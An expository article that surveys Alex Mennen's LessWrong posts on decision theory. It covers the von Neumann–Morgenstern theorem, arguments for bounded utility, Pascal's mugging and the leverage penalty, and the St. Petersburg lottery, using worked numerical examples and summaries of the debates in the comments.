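# Alex Mennen's writing on decision theory

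## Mennen's posts and the theorem behind them

Alex Mennen writes about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. The standard answer is to maximize expected utility. The agent assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, then scores each option by adding up the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the option with the highest total. Mennen asks what justifies this rule, how far that justification extends, and what happens to the rule when agents have to combine their preferences or reason about one another. Mennen posted as AlexMennen on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for technical work on AI safety.

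*Research Workshops*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, lists Mennen once, among MIRI's participants at a weekend workshop in Berkeley on 20–22 July 2018. The workshop brought together research interns from MIRI and a center at UC Berkeley, so Mennen was presumably an intern that summer. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with limited money and time, the account AlexMennen has 211 karma and thirty comments, some on the same questions about utility.

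The main posts, roughly in order of appearance:

- *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (the spelling is the original's) modifies AIXI, an idealized agent that can only optimize the input it receives, so that it cares about the outside world instead.
- *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies a theorem about combining people's preferences to "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal for an AI that acts on what humanity would want on reflection.
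- *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* (21 February 2013, 26 points from readers' votes) concerns gambles that the standard theorem leaves out.
- *Against the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior* and its follow-up, *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*, attack the idea that value simply adds up across the universe, with Pascal's mugging as the test case: a stranger asks for $5 and claims, without evidence, that a vast number of lives depends on the answer.
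- A post on legible reasoning describes an agent that commits itself to a weaker reasoning system so that other agents can rely on its conclusions.
- *Computational efficiency reasons not to model VNM-rational preference relations with utility functions* (25 July 2018, 16 points) came out three days after the Berkeley workshop ended.
- *When wishful thinking works*, which the Alignment Newsletter linked to on 10 September 2018, takes up an idea of the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant about beliefs that help to make themselves true.

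### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Much of Mennen's writing on decision theory relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, which LessWrong writers call "the VNM theorem". It starts with a set of outcomes, which are the ways things could turn out, described in as much detail as the agent cares about. A lottery, or gamble, is a probability distribution over finitely many outcomes. LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* defines gambles recursively, so that an outcome is a gamble, and so is a probability distribution over any finite set of gambles. A coin toss that decides which of two raffle tickets someone gets is therefore also a lottery.

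Write pA + (1−p)B for the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. Write A ≻ B if the agent strictly prefers A to B, A ~ B if it is indifferent, and A ≽ B if one or the other holds. The four axioms are then:

1. Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, either A ≻ B, or B ≻ A, or A ~ B.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
3. Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then there is a probability p for which pA + (1−p)C ~ B.
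4. Independence: for any lottery C and any p above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.

*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* has a slightly different continuity axiom. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B, and another is worse than B. The two versions of the axiom are equivalent given the other three axioms.

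If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function u that gives each outcome a real number, such that A ≽ B exactly when the expected value of u under A is at least as high as under B. For a lottery with outcomes O₁ to Oₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, that expected value is p₁u(O₁) + … + pₙu(Oₙ). Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries this way satisfies the axioms. Mennen calls such an agent "VNM-rational".

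Benya's *Why you must maximize expected utility* (2012) explains that two utility functions u and v describe the same preferences if and only if v = au + b for some positive number a and some number b. The function is therefore unique except for its zero point and the size of its unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A negative utility has no meaning by itself, because adding a large enough b makes it positive without changing any preference. The ratio between two differences in utility does have meaning.

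To see where the numbers come from, suppose an agent prefers a week in the mountains (A) to a day at the beach (B), and the beach to staying home (C). The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so we can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. To find u(B), we offer the agent a choice between the beach for certain and a gamble that gives the mountains with probability p and home otherwise. Suppose it takes the gamble at p = 0.9 and the beach at p = 0.3. Continuity guarantees a probability in between at which the agent is indifferent. If that probability is 0.6, the beach has the same utility as the gamble, so u(B) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

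That one number now determines choices the agent has never faced. A lottery with a 50% chance of the mountains, 20% of the beach and 30% of home has an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.62, slightly more than the 0.6 of the beach for certain. The agent is indifferent between the beach and a 60% chance of the mountains with home otherwise, so by independence it must stay indifferent when one replaces the other inside a larger lottery. After the swap, the lottery offers only mountains and home, with a 62% chance of the mountains, which is better than the 60% chance that is equivalent to the beach. If the scale ran from 20 to 120 instead, the beach would be at 80, still six tenths of the way up, and every choice would be the same.

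The general proof for a finite set of outcomes works in much the same way. Each outcome is matched with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the agent considers equally good, and the outcome's utility is the probability of the best outcome in that gamble. Replacing each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble reduces the lottery to a single probability of getting the best outcome, which is the lottery's expected utility.

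### Why anyone would accept the axioms

The usual defence of the axioms is that an agent who breaks them can lose money for nothing. Benya recalls an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the researcher whose views on Pascal's mugging Mennen later disputes. In it, an agent pays a penny at 11:59 to swap option A for option B, and another at 12:01 to swap back. Benya was not fully convinced, because an agent might break an axiom only when nobody is around to exploit the agent. Benya argues instead that the axioms describe what is needed to steer the future in one consistent direction.

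Independence is the most criticized axiom. Benya defends it with a bet on a fair coin that pays $10,000 for correctly calling heads, $100 for correctly calling tails, and $1 for a wrong call. There is a 3% chance that the organizer has left and the game is canceled. The call makes no difference if the game is canceled, and heads is better if it goes ahead, so the agent should call heads without analyzing the 3% case.

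Critics reply with the example of a parent who has one old car to give to one of two children. The parent may be indifferent about which child gets it and still strictly prefer to toss a coin, but independence requires the toss to be no better than either gift. Benya's answer is to include fairness in the outcomes, so that "my younger child won the toss" and "I picked my younger child" count as different results. This saves the axiom, but if any feature of a situation can go into the description of an outcome, an agent can justify almost any pattern of choices by describing the outcomes finely enough. Benya acknowledges this problem and replies that people don't care about most features of the world, and that the axioms still constrain their choices wherever they don't care.

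Benya is more relaxed about continuity and does not count it as a requirement on every coherent plan. By this axiom, someone who prefers $50 to $40 must also prefer $50 with some tiny risk of dying today to a safe $40. People accept such a risk when they drive an extra mile to save $10, though the preference sounds mad at first. The theorem also assumes that the agent is indifferent between any two actions with the same probabilities of the same outcomes. This assumption is rarely listed among the axioms, and Benya calls it "not at all a mild assumption".

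### Two limits of the theorem

The axioms don't fix the shape of the utility function. Suppose one agent's utility is the number of lives it saves, another's is the square root of that number, and each must choose between saving 100 people for certain and a 50% chance of saving 250. The first agent gambles, because the gamble has an expected utility of 125 and the certain option has a utility of 100. The second agent saves the 100 people, since its utility for that is 10 and its expected utility from the gamble is about 7.9. Both agents satisfy all four axioms, so the theorem gives no grounds for calling either irrational.

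Mennen has had to press this point on people who cite the theorem for more than it proves. In a comment collected in *All of AlexMennen's Comments + Replies*, Mennen objected to an introductory article that used it to defend maximizing expected value. The theorem guarantees that a rational agent has some measure of value whose expectation it maximizes. It does not follow that this measure is linear in anything, or that a rational agent cannot be risk averse about lives or years of life. (Mennen did add that altruists have good reasons, of a different kind, to be only slightly risk averse.)

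The article's author, MaxDalton, agreed that it was likely to mislead and revised it. The confusion came from two senses of "risk aversion". An agent breaks the axioms if it dislikes risk even after its utilities reflect how much each outcome matters. Economists also call an agent risk averse if the hundredth life saved adds less utility than the first, but this is consistent with the axioms. Mennen then complained that most of the article still treated value as linear in years of fulfilled life, which made the corrected paragraph look out of place. Mennen's posts on the Linear Utility Hypothesis criticize the same mistake of assuming that utility is additive because a utility function exists.

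The other limit is that the theorem covers only finite lotteries. The set of outcomes may be infinite, but each lottery can give positive probability to only finitely many of them. For example, the theorem does not apply to a gamble in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and the prize depends on the number of tosses, because that gamble has infinitely many possible results. The swapping argument does not extend to such gambles because independence allows one replacement at a time, and an infinite lottery would need infinitely many. Mennen's 2013 post describes an agent that satisfies every axiom but does not rank infinite lotteries by expected utility. Mennen's choice of the label "myth" suggests that many people on LessWrong had assumed otherwise.

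### Bounded utility, up-arrows and updateless choice

A utility function is bounded if all its values lie between two fixed numbers, and unbounded otherwise. Changing the scale cannot turn one kind into the other, so boundedness is a property of the agent's preferences rather than of the numbers used to represent them, and it affects how the agent values long-shot bets.

Two agents can each save 1,000 people for certain. The first agent's utility is the number of lives saved, which is unbounded. It will give up the sure thing for a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than a billion people, and it will accept any smaller nonzero chance if the number of lives is large enough. The second agent's utility for saving n lives is n/(n + 1000), which approaches but never reaches 1. Saving 1,000 people is worth 0.5 to this agent, so it will turn down any gamble with a 50% chance of success or less,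 however many lives are at stake. Mennen defends bounded utility but not this particular curve. In a comment on a philosophy paper about such gambles, Mennen found it implausible that the value of saving each additional life would already have dropped steeply at 1,000 lives, and would put the drop at some far larger number.

In Pascal's mugging, the mugger claims to control 3↑↑↑3 lives. Numbers this big don't fit in ordinary notation, so the debate uses Donald Knuth's up-arrows. A single arrow is a power, so 3↑3 = 3³ = 27. A double arrow is a tower of powers, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 3³, or 3²⁷, which is 7,625,597,484,987. A triple arrow repeats the double one, so 3↑↑↑3 = 3↑↑(3↑↑3), a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes. A tower of only four threes is a number with more than three trillion digits.

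An agent following updateless decision theory chooses a policy, a complete plan of what to do after each possible observation. It picks the policy that looks best before it has observed anything, then sticks to it. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer instead updates its probabilities on its evidence and then picks the best action. Benya's ideal reasoner is similar to the updateless agent. It writes its response to every conceivable situation into a giant lookup table, and its only real choice is which table to use.

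The two approaches can disagree. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would pay on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent therefore pays, and Mennen thinks the same kind of reasoning is right for Pascal's mugger.

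## Linear utility, Pascal's mugging and the leverage penalty

In December 2017 Mennen posted an argument against an assumption that people often make about very large stakes without stating it. Mennen calls it the Linear Utility Hypothesis, which is the claim that the value of adding some experiences to the universe does not depend on what else the universe contains. Suppose one unit of utility is the difference between nothing existing and one planet existing, with humans and other animals living on it for a while before they die out. If the hypothesis is true, n copies of that planet are worth n units, however large n is. The hypothesis is about whole lives and worlds rather than money or cookies, since most people know that the tenth cookie is worth less than the first.

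Mennen had never seen anyone defend the hypothesis itself, apart from people who cited the VNM theorem, which doesn't constrain the shape of a utility function. A decent argument does support a weaker claim. Let u(N) be the utility of a universe with N happy people. If u is smooth and n is tiny compared with N, adding n people raises utility by roughly n times the slope of u at N, so helping ten times as many people is worth about ten times as much. This holds even if u is bounded. For example, if u(N) = N/(N + k), with k at 10 billion and N at 8 billion, adding 20,000 people is worth 9.99999 times as much as adding 2,000. A jagged curve makes little difference in practice, because nobody knows the state of the universe well enough to predict when a small change would cross a jump.

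The same reasoning supports paying ten times as much to save 20,000 birds as to save 2,000. Mennen is sympathetic to it, but not convinced that people can influence only a tiny part of what they value. In any case, a utility function can be approximately linear over small changes without being linear over large ones. The Linear Utility Hypothesis requires linearity at every scale, including in cases like Pascal's mugging, where the stakes may be large compared with everything else that exists.

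### A civilization at stake

Mennen's main counterexample is a choice between two options. In the first, humanity is certain to grow into a civilization of 10^100 people with long and happy lives. In the second, there is a 10% chance of a civilization of 10^102 such people and a 90% chance that humanity goes extinct right now. Mennen expects almost everyone to choose the first and to think the second crazy. But if utility is linear, the second is worth 0.1 × 10^102 = 10^101, ten times as much as the first.

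A bounded function can reverse this. With u(n) = n/(n + k) and k = 10^100, the safe future has a utility of 0.5. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.1 × 100/101, or about 0.099, so the safe future's utility is about five times as high. Boundedness alone doesn't guarantee this result, because the safe future is better only if k is below 10^101. Above that, the function is close enough to linear at these population sizes that the gamble is better.

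One commenter objected that extinction should have its own negative value. If extinction counts as −X, the gamble is worth 10^101 − 0.9X, which falls below 10^100 once X exceeds 10^101. Mennen replied that the hypothesis allows no such extra penalty, and that any fixed penalty stops mattering if the populations are large enough. With X at 2 × 10^101, for example, the safe option wins the original choice, but raising the populations to 10^110 and 10^112 makes the gamble almost ten times better again. The commenter then said that no number of future lives would justify a 90% chance of extinction. Mennen called this a reasonable value judgment, but not one the hypothesis would predict.

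Another commenter was tentatively willing to gamble, and suspected that other people were reacting to the exponents, 100 and 102, which look close together. Mennen agreed that insensitivity to scale is usually a bias, but even thinking of the gain as a hundredfold increase, he refused to risk everything for it "after already winning pretty decisively".

In a smaller example, one person can either live n more normal years or live one normal year and then repeat it n times, with their memory of it erased before each repetition. Some year must be at least as good as the average, so if the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years, repeating that year would be at least as good as living normally. Mennen expects almost everyone to refuse the repetition, even if they expect the coming year to be better than average, because people care how their experiences relate to one another.

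This is a good objection to simple addition, but it doesn't show that utility is bounded. As a commenter pointed out, people might value experiences for their own sake and also value the relations between them, so that utility has a linear part plus something else. Mennen found that idea worth exploring but underspecified, and thought the civilization example still counted against it.

### The mugging as a test

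Yudkowsky introduced the mugger in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In his version, the stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill an enormous number of people unless the listener pays. Yudkowsky writes the number with four up-arrows, while Mennen uses 3↑↑↑3. The Effective Altruism Forum's article *Pascal's mugging* distinguishes the problem from Pascal's wager because the stakes are finite.

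The natural reply, that the stranger's story is complicated and therefore improbable, works less well as the stakes grow. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. But a short program can compute 3↑↑↑3, so a mugger can make the stakes vastly larger while adding almost nothing to the story's complexity. In *Pascal’s Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky grants that the complexity penalty might defeat a mugger who claims only 10^100 lives, since a full description of the mugger's powers could well take more than 332 bits, and 2^-332 is about 10^-100. Nick Bostrom's *Pascal’s mugging* retold the problem as a dialogue with a mugger whose powers are "strictly finite". By Yudkowsky's account, that mugger offers only 10^18 days of happiness, and Yudkowsky is willing to give a random stranger's claim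 to such powers a probability below one in 10^18.

Mennen treats the mugging as a way to measure people's preferences. People weigh a small, familiar amount of utility, such as the value of $5, against a ludicrously unlikely event whose stakes keep rising past the point at which linear utility favors paying. Mennen argues that basically everyone still refuses, however high the stakes go. That would make utility bounded, which is a stronger conclusion than nonlinearity.

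To support this, Mennen restates "my utility function is unbounded" without the technical terms. If you prefer A to B, then for any probability p above zero, there is some outcome C for which you would accept B instead of A in return for a probability p of controlling whether C happens. Suppose A is keeping $5, B is losing it, and the difference in utility is d. Losing the money is worthwhile whenever control over C is worth more than d/p, and an unbounded function always allows such a C. If the function's whole range is M, an agent will refuse every such offer with p below d/M. Someone who claims unbounded utility but would refuse every mugger is therefore contradicting themselves.

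This assumes that the person maximizes expected utility. One commenter proposed ignoring any set of possibilities whose total probability is below some threshold, and adjusting the threshold when the same decision comes up repeatedly, but admitted that this was an "ad-hoc patch". The rule's results depend on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. Any exact sequence of a hundred coin tosses has a probability of about 10^-30, so an agent that ignored each sequence separately would ignore all of them. The rule also breaks the independence axiom, because a preference between two prizes disappears once the chance of winning either is small enough. A second commenter suggested that tiny probabilities take too much computation to estimate. Mennen answered that an agent with unbounded utility would find the effort worthwhile, and would use its best rough estimate if it couldn't do better.

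### The leverage penalty

Yudkowsky wanted to refuse the mugger without giving up linear utility. His best candidate was a leverage penalty, whose rationale came from the economist Robin Hanson. If n people exist and one has unique power over all the rest, a randomly chosen person has a 1/n chance of being that one. The probability of a claim that you hold such power should therefore be penalized by a factor of about n. The n lives at stake and the 1/n penalty cancel, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

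But the penalty can make an agent impossible to persuade. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger tears open the sky to show that the powers are real. Yudkowsky estimates that no evidence a human brain could take in over a century would favor a hypothesis by more than 10^(10^26) to 1. This is far less than 3↑↑↑3, so the agent must still believe that the mugger is lying. By the same logic, a physicist would have to reject a simple and well-confirmed theory of dark energy if it implied that our descendants could number in the googolplexes (a googolplex is 10^(10^100)).

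Yudkowsky considers two ways such an agent could still end up paying. In the first, the torn sky is a billion times likelier if the mugger is honest, so the probability that he is honest rises from 1/3↑↑↑3 to 10^9/3↑↑↑3. With 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, the agent expects to save a billion lives for $5. It pays while remaining almost certain that the mugger is lying, which makes Yudkowsky "a bit nervous". In the second, which he prefers, the agent decides that its original probability was a mistake and replaces it. He allows this only if the sky really opens, not if someone merely asks the agent to imagine it. He admits that this is incoherent but excuses it by the agent's limited computing power. He points out that people can give a theorem a 50% chance of being true, then raise it to about 90% when they see a lemma that implies it.

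Mennen denies that the leverage penalty is people's reason for refusing the mugger. Suppose the mugger, after tearing open the sky, adds that if the claim about the 3↑↑↑3 lives is true, then so is some unrelated and fairly unlikely statement X. Later a third party offers you a bet on X. You would be confused and careful, but at good enough odds you might well take a bet that you would have turned down before. An agent with the leverage penalty would ignore the mugger's remark, because it bears on X only if the mugger is honest, which the agent considers astronomically unlikely. The test works well because the bet has ordinary stakes, so no huge payoff can make up for that small probability.

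Mennen also rejects the excuse about computing power. A person only has to think of a lemma to benefit from it, so by analogy, thinking about the torn sky should be enough, without seeing it. Suppose you give yourself a 10^-12 chance of ever seeing the sky tear, and if you did, you would give the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of being honest. Then, before you see anything, your probability that the mugger is honest is already at least 10^-15.

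There is also a problem of calibration, meaning how well an agent's probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose an agent gives the claim a probability of 1/N, where N is 3↑↑↑3, and let q be the chance that good evidence will someday raise this to 10^-15 or more. A coherent agent's present probability equals the average of its possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely it is to hold each. The cases in which the probability has risen to 10^-15 or more contribute at least q × 10^-15 to that average, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero. So q × 10^-15 is at most 1/N, and q is at most 10^15/N, which is practically zero. An agent that gives itself a 10^-12 chance of justifiably changing its mind therefore cannot also hold 1/N as its real probability.

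Yudkowsky's other defence was that probabilities have to sum to 1, so some hypotheses must get almost no probability. Mennen replied that Solomonoff-style priors also sum to 1 without giving such tiny values to hypotheses that are easy to state. By Yudkowsky's estimate, a human could never consider anywhere near 10^(10^26) separate hypotheses. Mennen therefore suggested never giving an empirical claim a probability below about 1 in 10^(10^26).

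Mennen is less convincing about Yudkowsky's nervousness, which the post treats as an admission that Yudkowsky's utility is bounded. An agent with bounded utility refuses to pay for a small enough chance of doing any good. But Yudkowsky's preferred agent also hands over the $5 once the sky opens, so Yudkowsky may have been uneasy about the strange belief rather than the payment.

*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents the penalty in more openly practical terms, as a loophole that lets people choose priors in which a scenario's probability falls in proportion to the size of their possible effect. Hanson's rationale at least gives a reason why the world might be like that. Without such a reason, choosing a prior because it leads to comfortable decisions looks like reasoning backward from the desired conclusion.

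### The argument that Mennen withdrew

Mennen also argued that the penalty would be wrong even for an ideal reasoner with linear utility, which should use updateless decision theory. Suppose there are 3↑↑↑3 copies of the agent, and a Matrix Lord, a being that runs our world as a simulation, will approach one copy in disguise and kill all the others if that copy doesn't pay $5. No other copy will experience anything similar. The agent is choosing one policy for all the copies, so it doesn't have to assume that a randomly selected copy happens to be the one approached, which is the coincidence the penalty is meant to account for. This hypothesis is therefore very unlikely, but its probability is far above 1/3↑↑↑3. With linear utility, a policy of paying would be worth much more than $5.

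A commenter pointed out that if there really are that many copies, ordinary frauds will approach some of them too, and a policy of paying costs $5 each time. Let r be the probability of the Matrix Lord hypothesis, and let N again be the number of copies. Paying saves about rN lives on average. If frauds approach a fraction f of the copies in an otherwise similar universe, paying also costs about 5fN dollars. N cancels, so if f is 10^-10 and a life is worth $10 million, paying is worthwhile only when r is above 5 × 10^-17, whether there are a thousand copies or 3↑↑↑3. In effect, the policy calculation reproduces the leverage penalty. The commenter added that paying might still make sense after the sky has opened, since very few frauds can make that happen.

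"Yes, it looks like you're right," Mennen replied, and promised a follow-up. In the follow-up, Mennen accepted the objection but argued that the question reopens each time a still larger universe is considered, so expected utility under the hypothesis does not converge and cannot determine whether to pay. The side bet and the calibration argument don't depend on the argument Mennen withdrew.

### Intuition, distance and the size of the bound

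Most of Mennen's case relies on what people would choose, and one commenter objected to that. People may at first feel that 1,000 lives and 10,000 lives are equally urgent, but on reflection they try to correct that reaction. The commenter asked why they shouldn't correct their reaction to the mugger as well. Mennen answered that a correction needs a reason. There is a reason in the case of 1,000 and 10,000 lives, because both numbers are tiny compared with the world's population and the utility curve should be nearly straight in that range. Mennen had seen no convincing reason of this kind for astronomical numbers.

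Another commenter agreed but pointed out that humans don't really have utility functions and can only try to make their preferences less inconsistent. Mennen conceded that this was important and that the post had ignored it. The claim that refusing the mugger proves a person has bounded utility is therefore too strong. It works better as advice that someone who wants consistent preferences and will never pay the mugger should choose a bounded utility function.

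Other readers argued that an event too far away to affect you can't change the value of what happens here. In the follow-up, Mennen called this little more than a restatement of the hypothesis and replied with a thought experiment. Alice and Bob are both in danger, and you can save only one. You then learn that someone has just made a copy of Alice, and the copy is safely on her way to a distant planet. Mennen would count this in favor of saving Bob, because Alice would still have another life. A less exotic example is someone who respects the wishes of a dead friend.

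These cases are good evidence that distant facts can matter. They don't show that a stranger's life is worth less because many different strangers live elsewhere, which is roughly what a bound on the value of population requires. Even the case of Alice is open to dispute. Mennen argued that identical copies can't have separate preferences about themselves, because they think and say the same things. A commenter disagreed, arguing that when a copied mind refers to itself, each copy refers to a different individual.

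Bounded utility has problems too. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* (2025), a more recent LessWrong post in favor of it, drew the objection that a bounded function can favor an option that is worse for every person affected. Suppose 10,000 people are in danger and the utility of saving n of them is n/(n + 1000). You can save 1,000 people, chosen at random, or take an 11% chance of saving everyone. Each person has a 10% chance of rescue under the first plan and 11% under the second, so everyone should prefer the second. But the function favors the first, which has a utility of 0.5, because the second has an expected utility of only 0.1.

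A commenter on the same post asked where the bound should be. A bound at some practical number looks like ordinary insensitivity to scale, and one so large that it needs up-arrow notation makes no practical difference. Mennen's own figures illustrate the problem. Suppose the mugger asks for $5 and has a 10^-15 chance of being honest, and a life is worth $10 million. Refusing is then justified only if the whole range of the utility function is worth less than about 500 million lives at today's value, which is far below the 10^100 used for k in the civilization example. Someone who wants a higher bound has to pay or find some other reason to think that the mugger is lying.

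### Zvi Mowshowitz's response

A LessWrong moderator featured Mennen's post, partly because of the discussion it had started. That discussion included a response by Zvi Mowshowitz, another writer on the site, published two days after the post. Mowshowitz would refuse the mugger at first but pay once the sky opened. He explained both decisions without bounded utility and called the leverage penalty "a crude hack".

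His explanation is that a decision rule affects how often certain situations come up. Muggers carry guns because people hand money to muggers with guns. If people also paid muggers who pointed bananas, muggers would carry bananas. Similarly, paying people who make unsupported claims about huge numbers encourages more such claims, so a good rule gives no extra weight to a number supported only by someone's word. A mugger who can tear open the sky has spent far more effort than $5 could repay, so paying no longer encourages people to lie for easy money.

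This is sensible advice about strangers, but it doesn't solve the problem for an agent with linear utility. As a commenter objected, the harm from attracting more frauds is trivial next to even a tiny chance of saving a googolplex of lives. Mowshowitz replied that agents who reason alike in all the other simulated worlds are making the same choice, so a bad rule does enormous harm too. His reply is close to the objection that had led Mennen to withdraw the updateless argument.

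Mowshowitz granted that bounded utility would also justify refusing. He set it aside partly because he didn't think his own utility was very bounded, and partly because he was thinking of a future artificial general intelligence. He argued that an AI serving the combined wishes of an effectively unlimited number of people would have effectively unbounded utility, even if each person's utility were tightly bounded. This argument works only if additional people keep adding enough to the total, which is very close to the hypothesis Mennen was attacking.

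## Unbounded utility and lotteries with infinitely many outcomes

The case against unbounded utility in Mennen's first post depends on how people react to strange offers. An older objection that doesn't rely on such reactions starts from the St. Petersburg lottery, a puzzle that dates from 1713. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on, doubling with each further toss. The first possibility adds ½ × $2 = $1 to the expected prize, the second adds ¼ × $4 = $1, and every later one also adds $1. The expected prize is therefore infinite, although every prize the player could win is finite.

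*VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* states the prizes in utility rather than money, so the problem can't be solved by pointing out that the millionth dollar is worth less to the player than the first. If utility has no upper bound, some outcome is worth at least 2, another at least 4, another at least 8, and so on. A lottery that gives the nth of these with probability 1/2^n has no finite expected utility. Bounded utility avoids the problem, because an average of utilities between 0 and 1 is also between 0 and 1.

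A commenter on the first Linear Utility Hypothesis post called this the most fundamental reason for bounded utility and thought Mennen should have included it. The commenter preferred a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage to the VNM theorem, because Savage derives both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. Utilities in Savage's theorem are always bounded because of an axiom called P7. Roughly, under P7, an agent that considers one action at least as good as every possible result of another must also consider it at least as good as the other action.

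To see how P7 leads to a bound, let G be the St. Petersburg lottery in utilities, and let G′ be the same lottery with a first prize of 3 instead of 2. If we replace every prize in G after the Nth toss with the smallest one, the resulting lottery is no better than G and has an expected utility above N. Since N can be as large as we like, G must be better than any single outcome, including every prize in G′. By P7, G is at least as good as G′. The same reasoning makes G′ at least as good as G, so the agent is indifferent between them. But G′ is better if the first toss is heads and identical otherwise, so the agent also prefers G′, which is a contradiction.

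Without P7, utility can be unbounded, but the agent might not rank lotteries with infinitely many outcomes by expected utility. The commenter thought this would make a utility function nearly useless, because almost any real choice has infinitely many possible outcomes.

The agent in Mennen's 2013 post relies on the same gap in the VNM theorem. A lottery can be treated as a vector, a sum of outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A basis is a set of vectors from which every other vector can be built in exactly one way, using finitely many at a time. No finite combination of outcomes adds up to a lottery L with infinitely many outcomes, so the axiom of choice guarantees a basis that contains both L and every outcome. A linear function can take any value on each member of a basis, so an agent could give every outcome a utility of 0 and L a utility of 1. It would satisfy all four axioms, which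 only constrain finite mixtures, and yet prefer L to every outcome L could produce.

A commenter doubted that such agents matter in the real world. Mennen agreed, and therefore proposed a separate assumption, the "extended von Neumann-Morgenstern hypothesis", that a rational agent maximizes expected utility over infinite lotteries too. No agent with unbounded utility can do this. Giving the St. Petersburg lottery an infinite value doesn't help, because the VNM theorem assigns a real number to every lottery the axioms cover, and an infinite value would break the continuity axiom.

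### Preferences closed under limits

Mennen also argues for the same conclusion using only lotteries with two outcomes. Suppose an agent's preferences are closed under limits, meaning that if a sequence of lotteries converges to A, and each of them is at least as good as B, then A is at least as good as B. The lotteries converge to A when the probability on which they differ from A shrinks to zero.

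Suppose utility has no upper bound, and let A and B be outcomes with utilities 0 and 1. Then for every n, there is an outcome Cₙ with utility at least n. Let Lₙ be the lottery that gives Cₙ with probability 1/n and A otherwise. Its expected utility is at least n × 1/n = 1, so it is at least as good as B. As n grows, Lₙ converges to A, because the chance of getting anything else is 1/n. By closure, A is then at least as good as B, which contradicts the assumption that B is better.

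A similar argument shows that utility is bounded below. If it were not, then for every n we could mix B with a 1/n chance of an outcome whose utility is −n or less. The mixture's expected utility would be at most (1 − 1/n) − 1 = −1/n, so A would be better than every mixture. But the mixtures converge to B, so A would have to be at least as good as B.

Mennen admitted that closure is much harder to justify than the VNM axioms. It is stronger than continuity because it rules out a sequence of ever better prizes that stay attractive as their probability falls to zero. Someone willing to pay Pascal's mugger has that kind of preference and would see no reason to accept closure. Another LessWrong user suggested that an agent with limited computing power can't reason about probabilities with infinite precision, so its preferences should vary smoothly with them. This might explain why real agents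 behave as if their utility were bounded, but it doesn't show that an ideal agent's utility has to be bounded.

### Lotteries that no evidence could support

The people Mennen argued with usually answered instead that an agent can have unbounded utility and never come to believe it faces a St. Petersburg lottery. Suppose outcome n has a utility of 2^n and the agent's prior probability for it is 2/3^n, so that the probabilities sum to 1. The expected utility is 4/3 + 8/9 + 16/27 + …, which is 4. If the probabilities were 1/2^n instead, every term would be 1 and the sum would diverge.

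No evidence the agent could receive would change its probabilities from the first set to the second. If the agent gives some evidence probability q, updating on it by Bayes' rule can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/q. Getting from 2/3^n to 1/2^n requires a factor of (3/2)^n / 2, which is about 29 for the tenth outcome and about 2 × 10^17 for the hundredth. This factor grows without limit, so no q above zero is small enough for every n. Even after seeing evidence it had given a one-in-a-million chance, the agent has an expected utility of at most 4 million.

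Mennen asked these people why they trusted expected utility for the infinite lotteries that an agent *could* come to believe in. They answered that anything else would be oddly discontinuous, though they couldn't say exactly how. They also suspected that Mennen's counterexamples all shared some other defect, such as including an infinite gamble that is better than all its possible outcomes. Mennen dropped this line of argument in the first post and instead used concrete cases like the mugging, which seemed more likely to persuade.

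The defence works for a prior that shrinks faster than utility grows, but Solomonoff induction doesn't provide one. As a LessWrong commenter pointed out, a program can pick a target utility at random and then search through the outcomes until it finds one at least that good. If it picks targets with the right probabilities, the program is a St. Petersburg lottery, and because it is short, the prior gives it a substantial probability. Such a program exists for any computable unbounded utility function. To keep expected utility finite, the agent would have to give large outcomes less probability because they are large, which is what the leverage penalty was meant to do.

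### Ever larger universes

In the follow-up post, Mennen returned to convergence as the main argument. Mennen had conceded that if there are N copies of you (N is again 3↑↑↑3), refusing is the better policy, because the money lost to frauds outweighs the small chance of meeting a Matrix Lord.

But there could also be N² copies of you, N of whom meet a Matrix Lord, with each meeting deciding the fate of N others. A policy of paying would then save about N² lives, far outweighing the $5 that roughly N × 10^-10 copies each lose to frauds in the smaller universe. The next universe has N² copies and only frauds, which favors refusing again, and the one after that has N³ copies, N² of whom meet Matrix Lords. Each new hypothesis takes only slightly longer to describe, so its probability falls by a modest factor while the stakes grow by a factor of N.

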